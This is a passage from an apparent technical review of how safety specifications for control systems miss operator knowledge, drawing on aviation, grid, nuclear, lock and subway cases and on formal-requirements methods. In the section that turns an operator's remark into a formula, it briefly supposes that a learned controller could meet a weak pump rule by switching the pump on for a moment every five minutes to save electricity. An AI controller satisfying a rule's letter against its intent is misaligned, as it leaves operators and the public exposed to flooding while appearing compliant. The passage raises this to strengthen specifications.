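An aircraft must not raise its ground spoilers, the panels that destroy the wings' lift after landing, or reverse its engines while it is still flying. The software therefore had to work out whether the aircraft was on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

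- The spoilers could rise if there was enough weight on both main landing gears to compress their shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The engines could reverse only if there was enough weight on both gears.

"Enough" meant at least 6,300 kg on each gear. The crew had no way to override either condition, even in an emergency.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain assumption is that an aircraft on the runway soon has weight on both gears. In an ordinary landing it does. At Warsaw, several things that pilots know about bad weather combined to make it false for nine seconds:

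1. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in such conditions, and the crew added it. A faster aircraft has more lift left when it touches down.
2. The tower reported wind from the front right, so the pilot banked slightly to the right to counter it. The right gear touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway.
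3. The wind had in fact shifted as a weather front passed, and was now pushing the aircraft from behind at about 18 knots. The limit for landing was 10. The aircraft was moving over the ground at 170 knots.
4. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Only then did the spoilers rise and the engines begin to reverse.
5. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels turning fast enough, took about four seconds more. The runway was covered with water, and the tires probably slid on it from the start.

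During the nine seconds, the pilot tried the brakes, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The bounce on the right gear had made both men think the aircraft was fully down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The aircraft slowed by about 1.95 m/s² on average between full touchdown and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at the same rate from first contact, when it was moving at 87.5 m/s, it would have needed 87.5² / (2 × 1.95), or about 1,960 m, to stop. That would have left about 70 m of runway. The margin is small for such a rough calculation, but it suggests that the logic mattered.

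The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The instruments showed the tailwind, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission listed the braking design and a gap in the operations manual as contributing factors. The manual allowed the extra speed, but its tables gave no way to calculate how much more runway a faster landing would need. The commission also recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

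An analyst using HSE's table would therefore probably count this accident under operation rather than specification.

### Solar inverters and the Blue Cut fire

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, and its software controls when it stops doing so. The inverters in this case did not use AI either.

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits. Protection equipment dealt with each one quickly and normally. The worst lasted about 42 milliseconds and was followed by the loss of almost 1,200 MW of solar power. NERC, which writes and enforces reliability rules for the North American grid, found in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) that the inverters had stopped by themselves and that the short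 circuit had not cut off any solar plants.

The grid lost about 700 MW because inverters calculated that its frequency had fallen to 57 Hz or below. The lowest it actually reached was 59.867 Hz. A short circuit can abruptly shift the voltage wave in time, which grid engineers call a phase jump. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 at 57 Hz, so when frequency is measured over a single cycle, a shift of less than one millisecond is enough to make 60 Hz look like 57 Hz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, and they then stayed off for about five minutes.

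The inverters' trip setting came from how manufacturers read a table in NERC's own standard, which listed 57 Hz for the western grid next to the words "instantaneous trip". According to NERC's report, this allowed inverters to disconnect if the equipment needed protection, but manufacturers had thought it required them to.

Another 450 MW or so paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. The standard required generators to remain connected during certain dips. A paused inverter remains physically connected but delivers no current. Some manufacturers called this "ride through", a term that grid engineers use for a generator that keeps supplying power. Some contracts with solar plants explicitly allowed the pause.

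Other rules made the problem worse. The electrical code required the plants' owners to buy certified inverters, and the certification tests relied on a standard for small generators on local lines. That standard favored disconnecting these generators so that they wouldn't keep a disconnected neighborhood live. An owner who followed the code could therefore buy inverters that conflicted with the rules for the high-voltage grid.

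Engineers who study short circuits know about phase jumps, and the manufacturers knew how fast their inverters reacted, but nobody had written down an assumption connecting the two, such as "a frequency measured over less than one cycle may be wrong during a short circuit". The manufacturers found the problem by playing recordings of the disturbance back into their inverters. They then agreed on a five-second delay before the inverters disconnect for low frequency.

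That fix was a change of setting. The pause at low voltage is harder to correct, since one manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement. Large losses of solar output also continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another wildfire, in October 2017. NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* covers two more events, both after short circuits that protection had again cleared normally.

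### Model checking in Finnish nuclear plants

Formal methods can also expose gaps before an accident. Since 2008 VTT, a Finnish research centre, has used model checking on the control logic of nuclear plants, including Olkiluoto 3 and the two reactors at Loviisa. The logic uses conventional function blocks that pass signals to one another, and no machine learning. Pakonen (2021) reports in *Model-checking I&C logics* that by 2020 VTT had found 66 design issues that its clients' projects confirmed.

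In 18 of them, a primary cause was something an operator did wrongly or at the wrong moment. Twenty depended on exact timing, often down to milliseconds, and eight on several systems interacting. Twenty-two could make equipment act when there was no reason to, which ordinary testing can hardly rule out. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation* presents 21 issues of this last kind. (The groups overlap.)

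Pakonen gives a simplified example. A safety function uses a high setpoint while a temperature is high. Once the temperature is back to normal, the operator should be able to press "reset" and return to the low setpoint. The model checker found a sequence in which this fails:

1. The operator presses "reset" too early, while the temperature is still high.
2. The temperature returns to normal.
3. The early reset and the normal temperature together cancel an internal signal that the logic needs in order to change the setpoint.
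4. The high setpoint stays in force until the temperature has fallen much further.

The original model had 56 function blocks and about 66 trillion reachable states, and the model checker took between 5 and 15 seconds. It tried pressing the button at every moment, including too early, which a tester would have had to think of.

Pakonen calls the early reset a questionable thing for an operator to do. It may be, but that is a judgment about how people act in a control room, and the Brazilian crews described earlier did several things that look questionable on paper. The tool can show that the sequence is possible, but someone who has worked with the system has to judge whether it is likely. In this case, the analyst had already modified the tool's sequence into a more probable one.

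The analyst in this example was also checking a different requirement when the problem appeared. So a model checker can find an omission that nobody was looking for, provided the omission causes a violation of a written property. VTT's projects mostly checked the logic as if its hardware never failed.

The 66 issues come from hundreds of models and thousands of properties. They range in importance from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. The Finnish regulator and utilities found model checking useful enough that it has become standard practice in the country's nuclear industry. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* (last updated May 2026) presents simplified versions of the issues as puzzles. The first, about locking a railway point, has "operator action" among its keywords.

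### Applying the records to learned controllers

None of these records covers a learned controller. They give no failure rate for installations like the one at the Fadhili gas plant, and they can't show whether an AI controller caused an infrastructure incident in 2025 or 2026.

Some of the faults would still carry over to a neural network. A network that received the same false frequency and had to follow the same 57 Hz rule would also have disconnected. One trained on recordings of short circuits might have learned to wait. But the utility's monitoring system recorded solar output about once every four seconds, so a 42-millisecond disturbance would usually fall between two samples. Such an archive would be a poor source of training data for this situation.

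Hindsight makes the counts harder to interpret. The requirement for weight on both gears was defensible before Warsaw, because a looser condition makes it more likely that the spoilers rise in flight, but it looks like an obvious mistake afterward. Once people know what happened, they can also redescribe almost any accident as a missing requirement, which may inflate the figure for specification. Blaming the operator, as the commission did with the Lufthansa crew, can lower that figure by leaving a gap in the specification out of the count, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

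Near misses are a bigger problem. After the Blue Cut fire, the utility and the grid operator realized what to look for, and NERC lists eleven such losses up to May 2017, four of them on the day of the fire. The list starts on that day, so it's unclear whether there were earlier losses. NERC adds that some losses may be missing from the records because the inverters recovered between two samples.

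Incident records also undercount the specification gaps that operators fill. The Brazilian crew that restored its cooling circuit, for example, had no accident to report. These gaps are the most likely to matter when a controller takes over and people intervene less. A fall in manual interventions after the change is ambiguous, because the new controller may require fewer of them or operators may no longer notice when one is needed.

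HSE's headings would also need some revision before being used for learned controllers. Retraining a network counts as a change after commissioning, which is already the second-largest cause in the table, and some owners may retrain every few months. A situation missing from the training data could go under specification or design, and two investigators would probably disagree about which.

How much investigators can learn about a failure will depend on the data the plant has stored. The inverter manufacturers could reproduce their fault because recorders at the substations had captured the voltage waveform in detail. To do the same with a learned controller, investigators would need its raw inputs and the exact version of the neural network that was running during the failure. If the plant had stored only one sample every four seconds, they could replay the whole day and see nothing wrong.

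## Turning operator knowledge into formal requirements

An operator often knows about a gap in the specification before it causes trouble. To add that knowledge, an engineer has to learn what the operator knows, then write it down precisely enough for a prover to use. Most methods help with only one of these tasks, and each loses some of the operator's knowledge.

### Interviews about real incidents

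If an engineer asks an operator how she runs the station, she will probably describe the procedure. Cognitive task analysis, which Christiansen used with his chief engineers, avoids this by asking about concrete cases. One well-known form is the critical decision method, which the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, partly by interviewing fire commanders. An interview goes roughly like this:

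1. The operator chooses an incident in which her judgment made a difference and tells it from beginning to end.
2. She and the interviewer put the events on a timeline and mark each point where she could have acted differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected and what else she considered.
4. The interviewer changes the story. What if it had been raining? What would a new colleague have missed?

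The night operator at the pumping station might say that the level reading went flat while water was still coming in, so she walked to the basin, saw foam and started the second pump. She might add that a new colleague would have believed the reading. The interview produces a list of decisions, with the cues and reasons for each.

The method depends on people remembering something as an incident. The operator may never mention that she holds the flow down until morning, because nothing happens on those nights. She may also leave out a shortcut that could get her into trouble, as the Brazilian crews would have.

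### Asking when a command would be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis from Nancy Leveson of MIT, doesn't need an incident. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a flooded street, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of who or what can give which commands, and what information comes back. Operators appear in it as controllers, alongside the software. For every command, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe, in four ways. For "start the second pump", the answers might be:

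| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The pump stays off while more water comes in than one pump can remove |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The pump starts against a closed outlet valve |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Both pumps start together and send a surge to the treatment works |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after the basin is empty |

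Each answer becomes a requirement when inverted. In the last step, the analysts look for reasons a controller might give the unsafe command, including false information about the plant, so they ask when the level reading could be wrong. The night operator would say that it is wrong on Thursdays, whereas a designer might mention only sensor failure.

STPA analyses the diagram systematically, but the diagram may leave out part of the plant. If it omits the telephone line between the station and the treatment works, the analysis won't cover what happens when the calls stop. The table also still has no time limit to define "too late".

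### From a remark to a formula

Suppose an operator says in an interview, "When the level goes flat on a Thursday night, I put the second pump on, and I go easy on the works till morning."

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) can turn some of this into logic. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) explains that engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English to which FRET assigns an unambiguous meaning, and that they can export the result to various analysis tools. A sentence has slots for the scope, condition, component, timing and response, but none for the operator's reason for acting. The first half of the remark becomes something like "at night, when the level is flat, the controller shall within 5 minutes satisfy second pump on". The operator never mentioned five minutes. Leaving the timing slot empty would still set a timing, because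 FRET then takes the sentence to mean "eventually", and a controller that turned the pump on a week later would meet the requirement.

An engineer can also write signal temporal logic (STL) directly. With times in minutes, this example needs three operators:

- G φ means that φ holds at every moment from now on.
- F_[0,5] φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next five minutes.
- φ U_[0,480] ψ means that ψ becomes true within 480 minutes and φ holds until then.

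A first attempt at the part about the pump is

G( d < 1 → F_[0,5] p₂ )

where p₂ is true while the second pump runs, and d is the difference in centimetres between the highest and lowest level readings of the past ten minutes. The engineer has to calculate d separately, because a basic STL condition looks at values at a single moment, and a single reading can't be flat.

The operator spots a mistake. On a dry night the level is flat because no water is coming in, and the second pump would empty the basin and run dry. The engineer adds the condition that the first pump is running. She objects again, because if the foam freezes the reading at a low level, the controller never starts the first pump, and the rule never applies. They settle on the inflow, i, which requires a meter in the inlet. With q for the flow to the treatment works, both in m³/s, and m true from 06:00 to 22:00, the whole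 remark becomes

G( (d < 1 ∧ i > 0.1) → ( F_[0,5] p₂ ∧ ((q ≤ 0.7) U_[0,480] m) ) )

Every phrase has now acquired a definite meaning, whether or not it is the right one:

| Remark | Choice in the formula | What the remark left open |
|---|---|---|
| "goes flat" | Less than 1 cm in ten minutes, with water coming in | How long she watches before she distrusts the reading |
| "on a Thursday night" | Pump rule applies on any day and at any hour | Whether foam can come at other times, say when the dairy changes its shifts |
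| "put the second pump on" | Within five minutes | Whether the pump has to keep running |
| "go easy" | At most 0.7 m³/s | Whether a high flow does the harm or a sudden rise |
| "till morning" | 06:00 | Whether she means the clock or the arrival of the day shift |
| (nothing) | The flow limit applies however much water comes in | What to do if the basin is about to overflow |

The choice about the pump is bad because a controller could satisfy the formula by switching the pump on for a moment every five minutes all night. No operator would do this, but a learned controller might if it saved electricity.

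The last row shows a more serious problem. If inflow stays above 0.7 m³/s all night, the controller must either violate the formula or let the basin overflow. An operator would phone the treatment works and agree on how much it could take. The engineer can add a limit that the works can change, but someone still has to phone the works.

The formula also no longer mentions foam. If the station later replaces the ultrasonic sensor with a pressure sensor, nobody reading the formula could tell that the rule was no longer needed. The specification should therefore include the remark and its reason next to the formula.

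### Learning rules from logs

Control rooms store years of measurements, so engineers can also try to learn the rules from what operators did. In the simplest version, an engineer supplies a formula with a blank, such as

G( (d < 1 ∧ i > 0.1) → F_[0,τ] p₂ )

and an algorithm finds the smallest τ for which every recorded night satisfies it. More ambitious algorithms search for the form of the rule too, often with the help of records that somebody has labelled good or bad. The output is a formula with numbers in it, which is more than an interview usually provides.

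But the numbers describe what the operator did without explaining why. Suppose she started the pump within four minutes on 49 nights and took twelve on the fiftieth because she was on the phone. The algorithm returns τ = 12. The basin didn't overflow that night, but the record doesn't show whether a twelve-minute delay is safe or she was just lucky.

Logs also leave out the accidents that operators prevented. The operator ran the second pump on nights with foam and left it off on other nights, so the log doesn't show what happens when there is foam and nobody acts. An algorithm looking for the causes of overflows would find that the basin never overflows, with or without the second pump, and could conclude that running the pump on Thursdays wastes electricity. More years of data wouldn't help as long as she does her job well. To learn what the pump prevents, engineers need a simulation that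 includes foam, a carefully limited trial or a conversation with her.

Dei Vilkinsons, head of the software company HASH, describes a similar problem with supply chains in *HASH* (2026), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). HASH found that companies' data were often messy or incomplete, or left out the decisions that shape how a system works.

Logs are still useful for choosing what to ask operators about. When an operator switches to manual control, changes a setpoint or starts a pump and no procedure explains why, the operator is using knowledge that the procedures leave out. Interviewers can use a list of these actions to ask about shifts that nobody remembers as incidents.

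### Language models as interviewers

Language models can read the manuals and ask operators questions on every shift. *FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a live model of a food production line in this way. The paper points out that a plant may document its food-safety steps only at a high level and leave details, such as when to change a machine setting, to individual operators.

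The language model extracts the production steps from the plant's documents, and the operator approves the resulting diagram. The system then matches live measurements to the steps, and stops to ask the operator when a measurement could belong in more than one place. In one example, either of two temperature readings could have come from the sterilizer's holding tube, and the operator had to say which one did.

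Pulse and colleagues tested the system on 16 production processes at an Australian food manufacturer. It recovered 214 of 225 steps and added 10 that didn't belong. The missing steps included peeling and washing for one frozen product. A version that never asked questions attached 75% of the ambiguous measurements to the wrong step. The version that asked got none wrong, which the design nearly guarantees because a person makes those decisions. Building a model with the system took about a sixth of the time one person needed by hand.

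The test scored FacProcessTwin against the manufacturer's document, so the scores show how well it recovers what somebody had already written. The question about the holding tube did bring out something unwritten, but it came up because two readings looked alike. The pumping station has only one level reading, and the manual presumably describes it as measuring the level, so nothing would prompt a question about foam.

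A model instructed to look for ways the reading could be wrong might well produce a question about foam, a familiar problem with ultrasonic sensors. The operator would then supply the details about the dairy and the Thursdays. Payne, Tamma and de Berardinis (2026) use a model for a related task in IDEA2, a workflow for building formal vocabularies. The model drafts questions that the vocabulary should be able to answer, and industry experts review them.

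There is little evidence on completeness, and it is not very encouraging. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tried a language model with document search on hazard analysis for a small manufacturing example. This took less of the experts' time than the usual workshops, but the list of hazards was less complete than the one the experts produced alone. A tired operator may also agree to a suggestion because it sounds plausible, so engineers should keep her own words along with the model's summary.

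### The Princess Marijke locks

In the Netherlands, the Princess Marijke complex connects the Rhine to the canal that leads to Amsterdam. It has two locks and a flood barrier, and an operator gives commands to conventional control software. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke* (Groote and Volk, 2025) uses 374 lines of mCRL2, a language for modelling systems that exchange messages, to define what this software should do. The model covers broken lights and failed sensors and has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ states. Groote and Volk also wrote 53 separate requirements and checked that the model meets all of them, which led them to repair a number of oversights. One requirement took more than 200 lines of logic, mainly because it had to account for possible failures.

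Developers in an earlier project had automatically generated a controller for the same locks from a list of requirements. The list omitted the requirement that the barrier must not move in emergency mode, so the controller could start the barrier's motors during an emergency. The developers did not notice this in simulation and learned of it from Groote and Volk, who recommend writing many requirements, ideally in independent teams.

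The Dutch standard requires the traffic lights to turn red when an operator presses the emergency button, but it does not specify whether they may turn green again before the emergency is over. Groote and Volk asked experts, who replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. Apparently nobody had decided, so there was no tacit knowledge to elicit. Groote and Volk allowed the lights to turn green, as the earlier project had, although they find this unnatural and want further discussion.

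They also recorded the reason for a rule that looks inconsistent. The barrier may open only if its lights actually show red, but it may close once the controller has sent the command to turn them red, even if they don't. Otherwise a single broken light could prevent an operator from closing the barrier against a flood. Without this explanation, a later engineer might mistake the rule for an error and change it.

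Groote and Volk worked mainly from public documents and avoided long discussions with the people responsible for running the locks so that they wouldn't disclose anything confidential. Their specification shows how much an engineer can find by being precise, but readers can't learn from it what the lock operators would have added. They acknowledge that the model may differ from the behavior wanted.

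### The Flushing line

Conversation took up much more of the work on New York's Flushing subway line. Thales was supplying the line with a new system in which computers on the trains and beside the track communicate by radio to keep trains apart. ClearSy, a French engineering company, set out to prove that the whole system prevents collisions, speeding and derailments at unlocked switches. The proof had to cover drivers, brakes and older signalling equipment as well as the new computers. None of these computers was a learned controller.

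In *System level formal verification*, Sabatier and Burdy (2013) describe how their team tried to devise a collision scenario and asked the designers why it couldn't happen. The answer became either a property to prove or an assumption. They advise against reading all the documents first, because project documents describe how things work and rarely why an accident is impossible. Discussions with Thales and the transit authority averaged about four hours every two weeks, and this phase took half of the total effort.

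One of their examples concerns a signal in front of a switch. The staff who control the line may cancel a train's route, which turns the signal red and allows the switch to move. If a train is already close, in what engineers call the approach zone, the switch stays locked for a time T. A driver who can see the red signal stops within a time Tₛ and a distance Dₛ. Let F be the position of the signal, V the point from which drivers can see it and A the start of the approach zone. The switch is safe if

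T > Tₛ, F − V > Dₛ and F − A > Dₛ

If a train has not yet reached both V and A at cancellation, it stops before the signal, because at least Dₛ remains. If it has passed both V and A, it stops within Tₛ, while the switch is still locked. If that stop is beyond the signal, the track equipment detects the train and keeps the switch locked.

Two of the argument's assumptions are slightly wrong. A driver who has almost reached the signal can no longer see it, and the track equipment detects the train only a little way past it. If a train is standing in that gap when the route is cancelled, its driver doesn't see the red light, and the equipment hasn't yet detected it beyond the signal. After time T, the switch can unlock in front of the train. Drivers presumably know where a signal disappears from view, but someone has to write the assumption down before drivers can correct it.

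Other assumptions seemed too obvious to mention. The trains measure their speed partly from an axle with brakes but no motor, and the team assumed that such an axle can't turn faster than the train is moving. Sabatier and Burdy show that it can if it is turning fast on a slippery rail while the train slows down sharply. The team kept the assumption because such cases were considered unrealistic, and judging that takes people who know how wheels behave on rails.

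Translating the arguments into formal models and proving them took another third of the effort. When a step didn't follow, the engineers had to identify the assumption they had been relying on and state it. The assumptions often changed in the process. ClearSy found only in this last stage that a train rolling backwards for a moment, before its motors had fully cut out, could make the braking calculation wrong. The slopes on the line probably ruled this out, but nobody had checked.

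The remaining sixth of the effort went into proofreading and a "book of assumptions" in plain English. For each assumption, the book gives a precise definition, the people who can confirm it and an example of what happens if it is false. Some assumptions are about people, for instance that a driver who restarts a failed train in manual mode must proceed by sight to the next signal. A driver who has never seen a formal proof can read that and say whether colleagues do it.

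The engineers spoke mostly with designers and railway specialists, so their method was better suited to learning why the design worked than what drivers did every day. They also left out the software code and the internal design of the older signalling. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes a later proof for the Paris metro as a way to uncover and record the designers' know-how. Both accounts come from ClearSy, which sells such proofs.

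### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The Flushing proof took several person-years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants AI to make such work much faster, and it has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI program. David Dalrymple, who had proposed guaranteed safe AI with his colleagues, led the program at first. In its original 2024 plan, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and set aside £18 million to develop specialized AI models.

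ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and chose to start with cybersecurity, where it considered the need more urgent. Projects from the first round continued.

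Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the program's director, set out the revised program in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. The program therefore aims to help people state their goals, assumptions and requirements, including when "knowledge is tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties". The crew in the Brazilian leak test had to piece together knowledge held by several parties.

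Vilkinsons (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI* that HASH leads the program's research on how people and AI work together on specifications. The results so far are preliminary. According to the program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, HASH's team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. That is a substantial number of interviews, but it doesn't show how much of what those people know reached the models. In his June 2026 interview with ARIA, Vilkinsons said that important factors tend to stay in people's heads and that "we lack good ways of surfacing them today". His colleague Ciaran Morinan added that it can take a while to discover that two people mean different things by "specification".

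HASH is also developing Brunch, an AI-guided interview that turns a rough idea into a structured specification. HASH's *Brunch* calls the software immature and does not yet recommend using it. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications of the program's tools. But cybersecurity comes first and the program is due to end in late 2027, so there may be little time to try the tools with pumping station operators.

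## Checking that a specification says what was meant

The night operator knows what happens on dry nights, but she was able to correct two drafts of the pump rule only because the engineer explained each one to her. She can't read signal temporal logic (STL), and the engineer, who can, had never thought about dry nights, so neither could have found the mistakes alone. Advocates of formal methods often play this problem down, arguing that a formula has an exact meaning and people can learn the notation. A few experiments have tested whether people can tell what a formula permits by reading it.

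### Reading rules for a robot team

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, report an experiment from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. They asked 62 people to judge rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never move. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a map and an STL rule that limited the blue team's movements, and there were three possible answers:

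- Every plan that obeys the rule wins.
- No plan can obey the rule.
- Some plans obey the rule and still lose.

In the terms used for the pumping station, participants had to decide whether S implies R, with every relevant fact about the domain on the screen.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 rules were valid.

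Participants usually recognized a valid rule, but when a rule allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped checking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, accepting a bad rule is a worse mistake than rejecting a valid one.

Participants read the rules as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length of the rule, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made a significant difference to their accuracy. (The pump rule has roughly 20 symbols.) Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. The 13 participants familiar with them were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

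The laboratory followed up in 2024 with 55 people and a similar game that had only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers wanted to know whether active learning, in which students work with the material instead of just reading it, would help. They put 51 of the participants into three groups, and the other four talked through their reasoning aloud. A control group judged ten rules. Before answering, the other two groups had to draw either three winning paths that obeyed the rule or one losing path that obeyed it. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

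Overall accuracy was 65%. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, but with some 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points. Drawing paths took people about twice as long. The rise from 45% to 65% doesn't show progress, because the second test had fewer possible answers.

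The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. People who misjudged a bad rule had often drawn legal paths, but they drew three that won and concluded that every legal path would win. One participant instead imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and asked whether the rule would stop it.

Both experiments used a toy world, a single session and mostly novices, and Siu and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to real validation work. An operator judging a rule about her own pumps knows far more about the situation than someone who has just learned the game, but she may also read the rule less literally. Siu and colleagues cite older research on Z, another formal language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when the symbols referred to real things. The engineer partly wants the operator to reason this way, but it could lead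 her to approve a rule because she reads it as saying what it should.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) concludes from education research that direct instruction alone is unlikely to overcome common misconceptions about linear temporal logic, which is related to STL but has no measured values. Nobody seems to have repeated the Lincoln Laboratory experiments with people who run plants.

### Restating a formula in plain language

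The closest later evidence comes from a different task. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, built a system in which users never see a formula. A language model translates the user's requirement into STL. Software then translates the STL back into English without using the original request, so the restatement can't correct a mistake in the STL. The user accepts the restatement or corrects it, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

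In one of their examples, a user asks for a blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The restatement reads "closed at some point" within the next 300 seconds. The user objects, and the model replaces the operator F with G. The pump rule has the same weakness in F_[0,5] p₂. The night operator would probably also have objected to "The second pump runs at some moment in the next five minutes."

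Experts checked 634 formulas that the automatic version of this loop had accepted and found 629 correct. In a separate test, people used the system in 280 sessions, covering 40 requirements with each of seven models. They accepted a formula in 202 sessions, and with the four strongest models in 154 of 160. Acceptance shows that the user was satisfied, but the formula may still be wrong. Ye and Yin also simulated a user who wrongly accepts one bad formula in ten. With one of the weaker models, the share of requirements that appeared settled rose to 92%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76% to 62.5%. With the strongest model, the share of correct formulas fell by only about two points.

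Restatements work here even though English text made no difference at Lincoln Laboratory. The users here had to recognize whether a sentence matched what they had in mind, which is easier than working out everything that a rule permits, as Siu's participants had to do. An operator can confirm that she meant "at most 0.7 m³/s until morning" and still not foresee what happens on a night of heavy rain.

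### Simulating the specification

Engineers can explore such consequences before anyone builds a controller by having a tool generate behavior that the specification allows. Alloy, a modelling language, produces examples that satisfy a specification and draws them as diagrams. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes how domain experts can look at the diagrams and spot errors, but notes that this needs constant human attention.

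For the pump rule, a tool could produce the following scenario. Foam has frozen the level reading, and water flows into the basin at 0.9 m³/s. The controller starts the second pump and holds the flow to the treatment works at 0.7 m³/s, as the rule requires. If the basin measures 50 m², like the one in the earlier proof, the water rises by (0.9 − 0.7) × 60 / 50 = 0.24 m a minute. Starting at 3 m, it passes the top of a 5.5 m wall in a little over ten minutes. The operator can see from this that something is wrong with the rule without knowing any formal logic.

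The tool has to search for nights like this one, because a simulation of typical nights would mostly show the station working. The earlier developers at the Princess Marijke locks ran simulations and did not notice that a requirement was missing. Yoav Hollander, who founded a company that sells testing software for self-driving vehicles, recommends mixing many unusual conditions at random and looking for near misses as well as accidents. His *Spec bugs* (2025) gives the example of a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. Hollander says such errors are obvious once found but impossible to list in advance, and he gives no figures for how many his method finds. A simulator can only mix the conditions that somebody has put into it, so the station's simulator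 would have to include foam.

### Boundary cases for operators

A tool can also choose the cases that would settle a particular doubt. The operator's "go easy on the works" left open whether a high flow does the harm or a sudden rise. So the engineer might write two candidates, one that limits the flow to 0.7 m³/s and one that lets it rise by at most 0.1 m³/s in ten minutes. Two nights tell them apart:

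- The flow is steady at 0.8 m³/s. The limit on the flow forbids this, and the limit on the rise allows it.
- The flow jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 m³/s within a minute. The limit on the flow allows this, and the limit on the rise forbids it.

Someone at the treatment works can say which night would cause trouble. If both would, the specification needs both limits.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) automates this step. Its software finds a case on which two candidate formulas differ and keeps the formula that matches the user's answer. In the experiments, a program took the place of the user. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports on a tool tested with people, TiCoder, which generates several versions of a program and asks the developer about inputs on which they differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they correctly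 judged rose from 40% to 84%. The programs were short benchmark exercises, and the participants were used to reading code.

If a rule requires the standby pump to start "eventually", no finite set of ordinary examples can distinguish it from every rule that sets a time limit. An example in which the pump starts at step 50 also satisfies "within 50 steps" and every longer limit, and an example in which it never starts breaks all of these rules. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) discusses this case. In a plant, this is mainly a reason to avoid "eventually". Once the engineer proposes a limit of five minutes, an example in which the pump starts after six distinguishes it from any limit of six minutes or more.

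The more practical limit is that a tool's questions cover only the differences between the candidate specifications it has, so none will be about foam if no candidate mentions it.

### Breaking the controller on purpose

Engineers can test whether a specification forbids bad behavior, rather than whether it allows good behavior. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a working system and check each altered version against the specification. If an altered version passes, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled IronFleet's duplicate check.

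Applied to a controller that satisfies the pump rule, the method might give these results on a night with foam:

| Change to the controller | Does the rule forbid it? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| The second pump never starts | Yes | Yes |
| The second pump starts after four minutes instead of one | No | Probably not |
| The second pump runs for one second in every five minutes | No | Yes |
| The flow to the works jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 m³/s in a minute | No | The treatment works would know |
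| The flow stays at 0.7 m³/s while the basin overflows | No | Yes |

A computer can fill in the middle column, but people who know the station must fill in the last one. The list of unsafe commands from a hazard analysis such as STPA would be a good source of changes to try.

The method finds real errors in software. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code. She examined some of the altered programs that still passed and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. *IronSpec*, which combines mutation with other checks, found ten specification errors in six real verified systems, at least one in each.

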